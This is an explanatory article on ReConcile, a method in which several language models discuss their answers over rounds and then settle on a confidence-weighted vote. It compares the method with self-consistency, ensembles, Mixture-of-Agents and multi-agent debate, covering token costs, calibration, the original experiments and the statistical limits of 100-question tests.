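# ReConcile and multi-model consensus: when discussion between language models beats voting

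## Ways of combining several answers from language models

ReConcile is a method for getting one answer from several large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *RECONCILE*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) had three different models answer a question, read one another's answers over a few rounds, and settle on a team answer by weighted vote. It is one of many methods that combine several outputs in the hope that they hold more information than one. Whether they do depends mostly on how the answers are wrong, especially whether they are wrong on the same questions. A panel here means the set of models, or copies of one model, whose answers are combined.

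### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question gets essentially the same answer each time. Under sampling, it picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same question can diverge at any token.

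A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, T = 1 leaves them unchanged. T = 0.5 squares them, and rescaling gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

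A single different word matters more when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. For example, if a model is asked how many cars are in a car park that held 3 before 2 more arrived, it writes that there were 3, that 2 more came, and that 3 + 2 = 5, and only then answers. A prompt can elicit this by showing a few worked examples or by telling the model to reason step by step. Each token depends on all the text before it, so an error in the second line usually carries through to the last.

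### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this variability into a method. It needs one model and no extra training:

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step about the question.
2. Sample m outputs independently, at a temperature above zero.
3. Read off the final answer from each output, discard the reasoning, and return the answer that occurs most often.

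For sampled answers a₁, …, aₘ, the method returns the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(·) is one when the two answers match and zero otherwise. Researchers in this field usually call this a majority vote, although the most frequent answer wins even if fewer than half the samples gave it.

One of the paper's examples can illustrate a small vote. Henry rides 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far does he ride between the stops?

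| Sample | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 40 |
| 3 | Second stop at 60 − 15 = 45; 45 − 20 = 25 | 25 |
| 4 | Second stop at 60 − 15 = 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 20 + 15 = 35; 60 − 35 = 25 | 25 |

Rows 1 to 3 follow outputs that the paper prints for PaLM, a Google model of the time, and the other two are invented to complete the vote. Row 2 was PaLM's greedy answer, so a user who asked once, without sampling, would have got 40. Here 25 wins with three votes, and the other two answers get one each. It would still win with two votes if the other three answers all differed from one another. But if three of the five samples had left out the last 15 miles, the vote would have returned 40. The method relies on sound reasoning reaching the same answer by different routes while mistakes lead to different answers. Arithmetic slips often do vary in this way,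 but a misconception may not, because the same model can repeat it in sample after sample.

In 2022, taking 40 samples per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. An OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, also gained 17.9 points, rising from 60.1% to 78.0%, while the weakest model in the study went only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also found that 5 or 10 samples usually bring most of the benefit. The two large gains came from models that got about four questions in ten wrong with a single answer, and newer models have less room to improve on GSM8K. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (May 2026) measured 90.7% accuracy on 150 GSM8K problems for a single greedy answer from Ministral 3 8B, a small open model.

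Hu and colleagues also found that voting over three sampled answers lowered that same model's score to 74.7%. The vote got 27 problems wrong that the greedy answer had got right, and corrected only 3. Some samples at temperature 0.7 contained garbled arithmetic or no readable answer, and they blame a badly chosen temperature. Each sample also had only a third of the greedy answer's length limit, which may have hurt too. Sampling can lower the quality of each answer, so voting beats the greedy answer only if it more than makes up for that loss.

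ReConcile weights its votes, an approach Wang and colleagues also tested in 2022. They weighted each sample by the probability the model had assigned to it, adjusted for length. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 74.1% with this weighting and 74.4% with an unweighted vote. The model gave its right and wrong outputs nearly the same probability, so the weights did little to distinguish them.

### What makes a panel better than its members

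Machine learning had a theory of combining models long before language models. An ensemble is a set of trained models that decide together, typically by a vote, which may be weighted. Dietterich (2002) writes in *Ensemble Learning* that each member should have a reasonably low error rate and that members should often disagree, so that their errors cancel. *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?* (2019) more usefully defines two members as diverse if they make different errors on new cases.

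How much voting helps depends on whether the models make the same errors. Suppose three models answer questions with two possible answers, and each is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 21.6% of the time. If all three fail on the same questions, the vote is wrong 30% of the time, no better than one model alone. Low individual error matters just as much. Dietterich (2000) points out in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* that voting increases the error rate when the models' errors are uncorrelated and each model is wrong more than half the time. For example, if three independent models are each wrong 60% of the time, the vote is wrong 64.8% of the time.

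Diversity also usually falls as accuracy rises, because models that are nearly always right make few errors that could differ. Adding a weaker model that makes different errors can increase the panel's diversity, but it lowers the average accuracy of its members.

Self-consistency is an ensemble in which every member is the same model. A mixed vote instead takes the majority answer from different models that answer independently, meaning only that no model has seen another's answer. Different companies train their models on different data and by different methods, so their mistakes should overlap less than those of repeated samples from one model. Models can still give the same wrong answer to a question, however, and the vote then counts this shared error as agreement. In the 2022 experiments, ensembles of several models did much worse than self-consistency, but the models were very unequal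 in ability, which may explain most of the gap.

### Ranking and merging whole texts

Voting needs answers that can match exactly, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Two good summaries of the same article are rarely identical, so a panel needs another way to decide on open-ended writing. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the options. Some systems route each question to one suitable model before any model answers, some average the models' token probabilities during writing, and others either select one of the complete outputs or write a new one from them.

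*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) first selects the best responses and then merges them. No open model of the day dominated the others. Among the eleven tested, Vicuna won most often, but it gave the best response to only 21% of 5,000 instructions. The system collects a response from all eleven and forms the 55 possible pairs. A small trained model reads the instruction with both responses in a pair and scores which is better. Adding up these scores gives a ranking, and a second trained model, with 3 billion parameters, reads the top three responses and writes a new one. Merging might join the strong parts of several responses into one better than any of them, which selection alone cannot do. With ChatGPT as judge, the merged responses had an average rank of 3.2 among twelve methods, against 3.9 for the best single model.

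Mixture-of-Agents uses prompts instead of special training. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a first layer of models, the proposers, answers the instruction. Each model in the next layer receives all those answers, with an instruction to combine them into one response and a warning that some may be biased or wrong. After a few layers, a single model, the aggregator, writes the final text. Six open models in three layers scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. The score is how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a response to a reference answer, corrected for length. Merging the answers also clearly beat having the aggregator pick one of them.

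The paper credited diversity for part of this, because in a two-layer version six different proposers scored 61.3% and six samples from one model scored 56.7%. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, where six samples from the strongest proposer, WizardLM-2-8x22B, scored 65.7% and the mixture scored 59.1%. The results seem to differ because the two papers sampled different models repeatedly. The original paper's 56.7% matches its figure for Qwen1.5-110B as the only proposer, and the same table lists WizardLM at 63.8%, above the six-model mixture. Adding a model that wins 25% of comparisons, as the weakest proposer did, dilutes the answers of a model that wins 53%.

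Li and colleagues then ran three small specialist models on tests of general knowledge, code and mathematics, using the same aggregator throughout. On every test, six samples from the best specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tried. The margin was nearly four points on code, under one on mathematics, and a tenth of a point on general knowledge. Getting that advantage requires knowing in advance which model is best at the task. When the researchers combined the three tests into one, two of the mixtures scored higher, by less than half a point.

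### Revising after reading other answers

Voting, ranking and merging all use the models' first answers as they are. In a discussion, each model is shown the others' answers and may change its own. Papers often call this multi-agent debate, though no model has to take an opposing side.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) established the basic method. Several copies of one model answer the question separately. Each copy then receives the other copies' full responses, followed by the prompt "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response". This repeats for as many rounds as the experimenter wants. When the prompt presented the other answers merely as additional advice, the copies were slower to agree and their final answers were better.

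In one example, two copies of ChatGPT are asked for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy gets confused by the algebra and answers 225. The other correctly calculates 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. After reading this, the first copy corrects its count of rubies but makes a new mistake about the emeralds and answers 560. After another round, both answer 595.

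A vote between 225 and 595 would have been a tie. Discussion can even reach a right answer that nobody gave at the start, which a vote cannot do, and Du and colleagues report several such cases. But discussion can also lead a copy that was right to adopt another copy's wrong answer, and they saw panels converge on a false answer and affirm it confidently. Consensus, the state in which every member gives the same answer, therefore does not establish that the answer is true.

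Three copies of ChatGPT solved 85% of 100 GSM8K problems after two rounds of discussion, compared with 81% by majority vote and 77% with a single answer. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the lead over voting could be due to chance. The lead was much larger on made-up arithmetic expressions, where discussion reached 82% and voting 69%. Nearly all the tests used copies of one model. The exception paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 problems. ChatGPT solved 14 alone, Bard solved 11 alone, and the two solved 17 through discussion.

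A discussion also needs a stopping rule. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, finds that most systems decide by majority vote, consensus or a judge model, and that almost all limit the number of rounds in case the members never agree.

### Equal calls and equal tokens

Besides the problem of its size, the GSM8K comparison was uneven because the majority vote used three generated answers, while three copies over two rounds generate at least six. More samples would have helped the vote too, so some of the lead may have come from extra computation. An equal-budget comparison removes this advantage by giving each method the same number of generated answers.

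Ways of combining answers can differ greatly in the resources they use. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three measures: the number of calls to a model, the total number of tokens read and written, and the price, which is a weighted sum of tokens read and tokens written. Counting calls makes discussion look much less demanding than counting tokens does, because every model has to reread the others' answers in every round.

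Discussion between models uses more tokens than self-consistency with the same number of calls. Suppose a question is 100 tokens long and each answer is 200. With nine samples, self-consistency writes 1,800 tokens and reads 900, or only 100 if the provider processes the question once for all nine. Three models that answer once and then discuss for two rounds also make nine calls and write 1,800 tokens. But in each discussion round, every model reads the question and three earlier answers, which is 700 tokens, so the panel reads 300 + 2,100 + 2,100 = 4,500. The discussion therefore uses 6,300 tokens in total, compared with at most 2,700 for self-consistency. Longer answers or a larger panel widen the gap.

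When Wang, Jain and colleagues compared methods this way on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, self-consistency usually did better than discussion. Methods given the same token limit can still use very different numbers of tokens. Hu and colleagues allowed every method 960 generated tokens per question. On MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, the three-sample vote typically used between 26 and 117 generated tokens, depending on the model, and a seven-call debate used between 422 and 518. These counts exclude input tokens.

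### Where ReConcile fits

ReConcile takes its discussion rounds from work begun by Du and colleagues, but has several different models take part, originally ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. The final answer is chosen by a weighted vote, in which each model's answer is weighted by the probability of being right that the model reports when asked. Because the models vote after reading each other's answers, those answers are no longer independent.

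ReConcile makes three, six or nine model calls per question, depending on how soon the panel agrees. Chen, Saha and Bansal gave self-consistency the same average number of calls, which equalises the number of answers but not the number of tokens. Unlike self-consistency, ReConcile uses several different models, lets them discuss their answers and weights their votes, so an improvement could come from any of these. Isolating the effect of discussion would require comparing ReConcile with a plain vote over the same models' independent answers, using as many answers as the discussion generates.

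## How ReConcile works, step by step

ReConcile has three phases: the first answers, the discussion and the weighted vote. It needs no training, only prompts and a little arithmetic, so it works with models that a user can reach only through a company's website or programming interface. In the original experiments, Chen and colleagues used Claude 2 through its web page. The ChatGPT model was gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and the Bard model was chat-bison-001, both from 2023.

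StrategyQA is a benchmark of yes/no questions that each require several facts. One example is whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan. The mountain is 3,776 metres high and the sea is about 3,740 metres deep at its deepest point, so the answer is yes, by about 36 metres.

### The first answers

Each model receives the question with instructions to reason step by step and to rate how likely its answer is to be right, from 0.0 to 1.0. Model i returns an answer aᵢ, an explanation eᵢ and a stated confidence pᵢ. Suppose model A answers yes with confidence 1.0. Model B answers no with 0.85, because it gives a much greater depth for the sea. Model C also answers no, with 0.75, because Mount Fuji stands on land.

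A model generates its stated confidence, such as "0.85", in the same way as the rest of its answer, and nothing ensures that the number matches how often the model is right. The early self-consistency experiments instead used token probabilities as weights, which software reads directly from the model's calculations. Chen and colleagues treated the commercial models as black boxes and asked them to state their confidence. Later studies have more evidence on how far these statements can be trusted.

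### The discussion prompt

If the answers differ, the discussion begins. For each model, the software assembles a prompt from the question and three further ingredients:

- the answers and explanations from the previous round, grouped by answer;
- the confidence that each model stated;
- the convincing samples for the other models, which are solved examples with human explanations.

The prompt also contains an instruction to review the solutions, say which points are right or wrong, and give an updated answer, explanation and confidence.

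In the Mount Fuji example, the prompt for all three models lists A's explanation under "yes" and B's and C's under "no". With this grouping, a model doesn't have to work out which explanations support the same answer. Grouping also makes the majority easy to see, which might sway a model even when the majority's reasons are bad. The prompt shows the original confidences, so B's appears as 85%, although the vote will give B's answer a weight of only 0.5.

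All the models revise at the same time, working from the previous round's answers, so no model gains an advantage from the order in which they respond. But if two models convince each other, they swap answers and still disagree after the round.

As Chen and colleagues define it, the prompt includes the model's own previous answer but nothing from before the previous round. This keeps the prompt from growing with every round, but a good argument can be lost. If A abandons its correct explanation in the first discussion round and no other model has taken it up, the second round's prompts no longer contain it.

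Later users of the method have simplified these prompts. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt ReConcile with four small open models as a baseline for its own method. Its prompt keeps the stated confidences but lists the other models' solutions without grouping them and omits the convincing samples. It also shows the model's own previous solution separately and adds explicit permission to keep it. Results from this version are evidence about discussion with stated confidence among different models, but not about every part of the original design.

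### How ReConcile chooses convincing samples

Convincing samples are the most unusual part of the method. The idea is that explanations differ in how well they work on a particular model, and that the other models can learn from examples what works on it. Chen and colleagues used four samples for each model. Finding one takes a question with a known answer and a human-written explanation:

1. Ask the model the question without the explanation, and go on only if its answer is wrong.
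2. Ask again with the human explanation in the prompt.
3. If the model now gives the correct answer, keep the question, the answer and the explanation as a convincing sample for that model.

One of ChatGPT's samples is a question about whether the tongue is part of a creature's head. ChatGPT first answered no. It stated that the tongue is in the mouth and that the mouth is part of the head, but did not connect the two facts. The human explanation is that the tongue is inside the mouth and the mouth is part of the head. With this in the prompt, ChatGPT answered yes. Bard and Claude 2 then receive the sample as an example of an explanation that changed ChatGPT's answer. With three models, each model's discussion prompt contains the eight samples that belong to the other two.

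A sample for Claude 2 shows a weakness of the procedure. The model was asked whether an astrologer would focus on the densest terrestrial planet for a Friday horoscope. It first answered no, correctly assuming that the densest planet is Earth, at about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with 5.2 for Venus. It then received a human explanation based on the true claim that astrologers associate Friday with Venus and the false claim that Venus is the densest terrestrial planet. Claude 2 changed its answer to yes, which matches the benchmark's answer key. The procedure checks whether an explanation moves a model towards the answer key, so a false explanation can pass if the key is wrong.

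The samples also take some work to collect. A model that gets 30% of questions wrong must answer about 13 to produce four mistakes, and an explanation won't correct every mistake. At an error rate of 3%, it must answer more than 130, so collecting samples takes more work with newer models, which make fewer errors on easy benchmarks. Some benchmarks have no human explanations, and on one of these, a test of reasoning about dates, Chen and colleagues ran ReConcile without convincing samples.

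The samples appear in the first prompt too. The main text calls that prompt "zero-shot", which normally means it contains no solved examples, but the appendix and the printed algorithm both include them. The first answers are still independent of one another, but they are not the answers the same models would give to the question alone. These first answers are the right baseline for measuring what discussion adds, because a comparison with answers to the question alone would also include the effect of the samples.

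Showing a model examples of confident human explanations can change how confident it sounds. Chen and colleagues report how Bard responded when asked whether ten gallons of seawater could crush a six-year-old. The expected answer is yes. Without the examples, Bard calculated that the water weighs about 82 pounds, nearly twice as much as the child, listed several uncertainties and answered yes with a confidence of 0.7. With the examples, it still answered yes, but its confidence rose to 0.95 and it argued that the child would probably drown, which is irrelevant to crushing. ReConcile's vote would give the first answer a weight of 0.3 and the second a weight of 0.8.

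### The weighted vote

At the end of every round, including the first answers, ReConcile computes a team answer:

team answer = the a that maximises Σᵢ f(pᵢ) · 1(aᵢ = a)

This is the self-consistency formula with one addition, f(pᵢ), the weight ReConcile derives from each model's stated confidence. Each model adds its weight to the answer it gave, and the answer with the largest total wins. If every weight were 1, this would be an ordinary majority vote.

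The function f is a fixed table:

| Stated confidence | Voting weight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 up to but not including 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 up to but not including 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or below | 0.1 |

ReConcile uses the table because language models tend to state high confidence almost regardless of the question. Numbers that all lie between 0.8 and 1.0 make poor weights because they are nearly equal. With three models and two possible answers, weighting by raw confidence can never change the result of a majority vote if every confidence is above 0.5, because the two models in the majority total more than 1.0 and the third can contribute at most 1.0. The table spreads the numbers out, so 0.85 becomes 0.5 while 1.0 stays at 1.0.

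In the Mount Fuji example, this reverses the result:

| Model | Answer | Raw weight | Rescaled weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | No | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| C | No | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| **Total for yes** | | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total for no** | | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The team answer is no with raw weights, by 1.6 to 1.0, but yes with rescaled weights, by 1.0 to 0.8, because rescaling lets one fully confident model outweigh the other two. That gives the right result here because A had the correct depth, but if A had been the one with the wrong depth, the same rule would have discarded two correct answers. Taken literally, a confidence of 1.0 means that the model cannot be wrong, which would justify following it however many models disagree. The rule therefore works well only if models rarely report 1.0 for wrong answers.

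A small change in one model's stated confidence can also change the outcome. If B had stated 0.9 instead of 0.85, its weight would have been 0.8 and "no" would have won by 1.1 to 1.0. If C had stated 0.8 instead of 0.75, its weight would have been 0.5 and the vote would have been tied at 1.0 each, which the formula does not resolve. A smooth function would avoid these jumps, but it would still have to distinguish between similar confidences.

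Chen and colleagues tried five versions of the weight table on StrategyQA and GSM8K, then used one of them for every benchmark. The versions scored within three percentage points of each other, so the exact values seem to matter little. They also report that rescaling lowers the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean better votes, though. Lowering an overconfident model's numbers will usually narrow the gap, but a vote depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. Halving every weight, for example, could greatly reduce the calibration error without changing any team answer.

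A more standard method is Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve to a model's past confidences and the record of whether its answers were right. Chen and colleagues decided against it because it needs many questions with known answers, and ReConcile is meant to work with only a handful. This choice may have reduced accuracy. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) compared Platt scaling with raw confidence scores in debates between GPT-4o mini and one of Microsoft's small Phi models on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. Final accuracy was 83.5% with Platt scaling and 80.1% with the raw scores. When the two models disagreed, the one that was right often did not have the higher raw score. This problem persisted with a different calibration method, which left GPT-4o mini's confidence well below Phi's even on questions that GPT-4o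 mini had answered correctly.

Another option is to train the models themselves. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make models state a confidence from 0 to 10 that reflects how likely they are to be right. It also trains them to use other models' confidences when revising an answer, which ReConcile handles only through the prompt. This approach loses the main convenience of ReConcile's table, which works even with models that only their developers can train.

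Weights matter only when the models disagree. If every model gives the same answer, any positive weights will select it, so three models at 0.3 produce the same team answer as three at 1.0. The team answer doesn't show how confident the models were, so a user who wants to know has to check the confidences separately.

### When the discussion stops

ReConcile checks for consensus before each new round. If all the models agree, it stops and returns their answer. Otherwise it runs another round, up to a maximum of R, and the weighted vote on the last round's answers determines the final answer.

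In the example, the first answers are split, so discussion begins. Suppose B adopts A's figure for the depth and changes to yes with a confidence of 0.9, while C stays with no. The weighted vote now favours yes by 1.8 to 0.3, but the panel is not unanimous, so another round follows. If C then correctly treats the question as one about relative height and also changes to yes, the panel is unanimous and ReConcile stops. The run has used nine model calls, three for the first answers and three for each of the two discussion rounds.

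Under this rule, discussion can't correct an error that all the models share at the start. If A had also answered no, all three models would have agreed, and the run would have ended after three calls with the wrong team answer and no discussion. Improving the discussion prompt, the convincing samples or the weights can help with such a question only by changing the first answers. The rule also protects a correct first consensus, since no model can talk another out of it. ReConcile uses extra computation only on questions where the models' first answers differ.

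The count of three, six or nine calls per question matches a round of first answers followed by at most two rounds of discussion. Elsewhere, though, Chen and colleagues describe up to three discussion rounds and list accuracies for rounds 0 to 3, where round 0 is the first answers. All four rounds would take twelve calls. The main StrategyQA result of 79.0% probably comes from the nine-call version, because an early version of the paper lists 79.0% after round 2 and 78.7% after round 3. Parulekar and colleagues also used three rounds in total, two of them for revision.

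The average number of calls per question depends on how quickly the models agree. With three models and at most two discussion rounds, it is 3 × (1 + u₀ + u₁), where u₀ is the share of questions on which the first answers differ and u₁ is the share still unresolved after one discussion round. If 40% of questions start a discussion and 15% need a second round, the average is 4.65 calls. A panel of similar models will usually agree sooner and cost less, but partly because the models make the same mistakes.

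Parulekar and colleagues instead generated twelve answers for every question, so their version seems to have continued even after an early consensus. It used about 33,600 tokens per question, compared with 15,800 for a mixed vote over twelve independent answers from the same four models. The original ReConcile prompts would have been longer still, because eight convincing samples of 60 tokens each would add 480 tokens to every discussion prompt.

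Chen and colleagues report that every StrategyQA question reached consensus by round 3. If so, the weighted vote, the majority vote and the individual models should all have scored the same in that round. But the early version of the paper lists 78.7% for the weighted vote, 78.0% for the majority vote, and between 76.7% and 77.0% for the individual models. Some panels must therefore still have been split in at least some of the runs.

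### Taking the parts away

ReConcile combines methods that people also use separately. Removing parts one by one shows what each version has in common with simpler ensembles:

| Members of the panel | Discussion | Weights | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Yes | Yes | ReConcile |
| Different models | Yes | No | Discussion between models, then a majority vote |
| Different models | No | Yes | Mixed vote weighted by stated confidence |
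| Different models | No | No | Mixed vote |
| Copies of one model | Yes | Yes | Ordinary discussion with a weighted vote |
| Copies of one model | No | Yes | Self-consistency weighted by stated confidence |
| Copies of one model | No | No | Self-consistency |

Setting R to zero removes the discussion. Each model answers once and the answers go straight to the weighted vote, which takes three calls. This is close to a plain mixed vote and should give the same result on most questions. The results can differ only if the weights favour an answer that the majority did not give, or if all three answers are different and the weights determine the winner.

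If all the members are copies of one model, ReConcile is essentially the multi-agent debate of Du and colleagues with stated confidences and convincing samples added. The convincing samples lose much of their purpose, which is to show each model what changes the others' answers, such as showing Bard what changes ChatGPT's. With three copies of ChatGPT, every sample comes from the same model's mistakes, so each copy reads examples of what would have changed its own answers. The copies are also more likely to agree from the start, right or wrong, in which case there is no discussion.

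If ReConcile used a single model and no discussion, it would be self-consistency with three samples, far fewer than the 40 used in that method's best-known results.

The parts in the table are less separable than they look. In ReConcile, the models read each other's stated confidence during the discussion, and the same confidence weights their votes afterwards. When Chen and colleagues tested a version without confidence, they removed it from both places, so the small loss of accuracy could come from either. The convincing samples may also affect both the first answers and the later revisions. To separate the effects of the samples, an experimenter would have to keep them in the first prompt but remove them from the discussion. To separate the effects of confidence, the experimenter would have to keep it in the discussion but give every vote the same weight.

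## The original ReConcile experiments

Chen and colleagues released their first results in 2023 and the final version of the paper in August 2024. The models they used are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. The comparisons between methods are still worth reading closely because most of them use the same few models.

The main panel was ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, and the main comparison covered five benchmarks: StrategyQA, GSM8K, CSQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems) and Date (working out a date from a short description). Smaller experiments used MATH, which contains competition problems, and ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. Calls to the commercial models were expensive and limited, so most experiments used only 100 questions per benchmark. The researchers ran each experiment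 at least three times on the same questions and reported the average.

### Scores against other methods

The table gives accuracy in percent. For discussion between copies of one model, it lists the best result from any of the three models.

| Benchmark | Claude 2, one answer, eight solved examples | Self-consistency, nine ChatGPT samples | Best same-model discussion | ReConcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
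| StrategyQA | 74.0 | 74.7 | 71.3 (Claude 2) | 79.0 |
| CSQA | 69.7 | 73.3 | 68.3 (Claude 2) | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | 85.3 | 85.7 | 83.0 (ChatGPT) | 85.3 |
| AQuA | 64.3 | 62.7 | 65.3 (ChatGPT) | 66.0 |
| Date | 81.3 | 70.3 | 75.3 (Claude 2) | 86.7 |

ReConcile had the highest score on four of the five benchmarks. On GSM8K, self-consistency came out 0.4 points ahead, and a single call to Claude 2 tied with ReConcile's three to nine calls. The eight examples in Claude 2's prompt were convincing samples, the same number that each ReConcile prompt contains. They made a large difference on GSM8K, where Claude 2 scored 79.3% without them. (The Date figure is puzzling, because ReConcile itself had no convincing samples on Date. The prompt may have contained ordinary solved examples instead.)

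The largest gain in the paper's abstract, 11.4 points, is ReConcile's lead on Date over a discussion between three copies of Claude 2. Its lead there over a single Claude 2 answer with eight examples is 5.4 points. An early version of the paper also reports a 7.7-point gain on StrategyQA over "the strongest baseline", again a discussion between copies of Claude 2. But those copies scored 71.3%, less than the 73.7% Claude 2 scored when it answered alone with no examples.

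Discussion between copies of one model had inconsistent effects in these tests. It raised ChatGPT's score on AQuA from 44.7% to 65.3% but lowered Claude 2's score on GSM8K from 79.3% to 70.7%. On AQuA, three copies of ChatGPT scored within a point of ReConcile, even though ReConcile's panel included the much stronger Claude 2. The two maths benchmarks therefore provide little evidence that the panel needs different models. That evidence comes from StrategyQA, CSQA and Date.

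The nine-sample comparison favored self-consistency in one way, because self-consistency generated more answers per question on average than ReConcile did. ReConcile needed a second discussion round, and therefore all nine of its calls, on only 12% of GSM8K questions and 9% of Date questions. On GSM8K, its average was therefore between 3.7 and 6.4 calls per question.

The comparison also put self-consistency at a disadvantage by using ChatGPT for it. Claude 2 was more accurate on all four benchmarks for which the early paper lists both models. On Date, a vote over nine ChatGPT samples scored 70.3%, while a single answer from Claude 2 scored 81.3%, so most of ReConcile's 16-point lead over self-consistency there probably reflects the choice of model. Chen and colleagues did not report a vote over several Claude 2 samples, which would have been a stronger baseline.

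ReConcile also beat a single answer from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on StrategyQA (79.0% against 75.6%) and was slightly ahead on CSQA and AQuA. It lost on GSM8K (85.3% against 90.7%), where GPT-4 had an advantage because OpenAI had trained it on some of that benchmark's training questions.

### How much 100 questions can show

A score of 79% on 100 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions, so the standard error here is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100) ≈ 0.041. ReConcile could easily have scored 75% or 83% on another random set of 100 questions from the same source.

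The paper reports a smaller figure, 1.6 points, beside the score. This is the standard deviation between runs on the same questions, so it reflects only the randomness in the models' answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes this prediction noise from data noise, the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. Reruns can't reveal data noise, because a model that always gave the same answers would show no variation between runs even if the 100 questions were unrepresentative.

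Differences between methods are easier to measure than this may suggest, because every method answered the same questions and a hard set lowers all the scores together. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the difference between two models' scores, when each model answers once, has about the same standard error as a single score, which would be four points on StrategyQA. Averaging three runs divides the error by at most √3, leaving it between 2.3 and 4 points.

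By that standard, ReConcile's 4.3-point lead over self-consistency on StrategyQA is one to two standard errors, so chance could explain it. The gaps of less than a point on GSM8K and AQuA are far too small to interpret. The five benchmarks together give better evidence. ReConcile's average lead over Claude 2 with eight examples is 3.4 points, with a standard error of roughly 1.8 at most, so the panel was probably better than its best member answering once. Its average lead over self-consistency is 5 points, but without Date it falls to about 2, and the standard error could be that large.

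Chen and colleagues also ran ReConcile on the full test sets of two benchmarks. It scored 78.4% on StrategyQA and 84.5% on Date, compared with 79.0% and 86.7% on the samples of 100, so the small samples overstated its accuracy only slightly. However, the experiments on how ReConcile works used 100 StrategyQA questions, and the differences of interest in those experiments are often only one to five points.

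### Voting and discussion, round by round

The early version of the paper lists StrategyQA accuracy after every round, for each model and for the team:

| Stage | ChatGPT | Bard | Claude 2 | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 71.0 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 74.3 |
| After round 1 | 71.3 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| After round 2 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
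| After round 3 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.7 |

The best single model scored 73.7% before discussion. A weighted vote over the three models' first answers scored 74.3%, a gain of 0.6 points. Two rounds of discussion added another 4.7 points. This is the paper's best evidence that discussion improved accuracy in a way that a vote over the same first answers could not.

The individual scores support this too. StrategyQA has only two possible answers, so three models either agree from the start, in which case ReConcile stops, or split two against one. If the lone model gave in every time, all three would end up with the first majority's answers and each would score 74.2%. They reached about 77%, so lone models that were right must have won the others over more often than lone models that were wrong. The net effect is small in absolute terms, about three questions in every hundred by majority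 vote and five by weighted vote.

The researchers also tested Self-Refine, a method in which one model criticises and rewrites its own answer. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT scored 66.7% with Self-Refine and 67.3% without it. Reconsidering its own answer did not help ChatGPT, so the gains from discussion probably depended on the content of the other models' answers and not only on a second look at the question.

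The table still compares a vote over three answers with a procedure that can generate nine or more. It doesn't include a vote over nine answers, with three sampled independently from each of the same three models. That vote could have done well, since repetition alone raised ChatGPT from 67.3% to 74.7% on these questions when it was sampled nine times, and Bard and Claude 2 might also have gained. The table therefore shows that two rounds of discussion were better than stopping after the first answers, but not that discussion was the best use of the extra calls.

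### Removing one part at a time

Chen and colleagues also ran ReConcile on StrategyQA with one part missing, a kind of experiment called an ablation:

| Version | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReConcile | 79.0 | |
| No stated confidence | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| No grouping of answers | 76.7 | 2.3 |
| No convincing samples | 74.5 | 4.5 |
| Three copies of ChatGPT | 72.2 | 6.8 |

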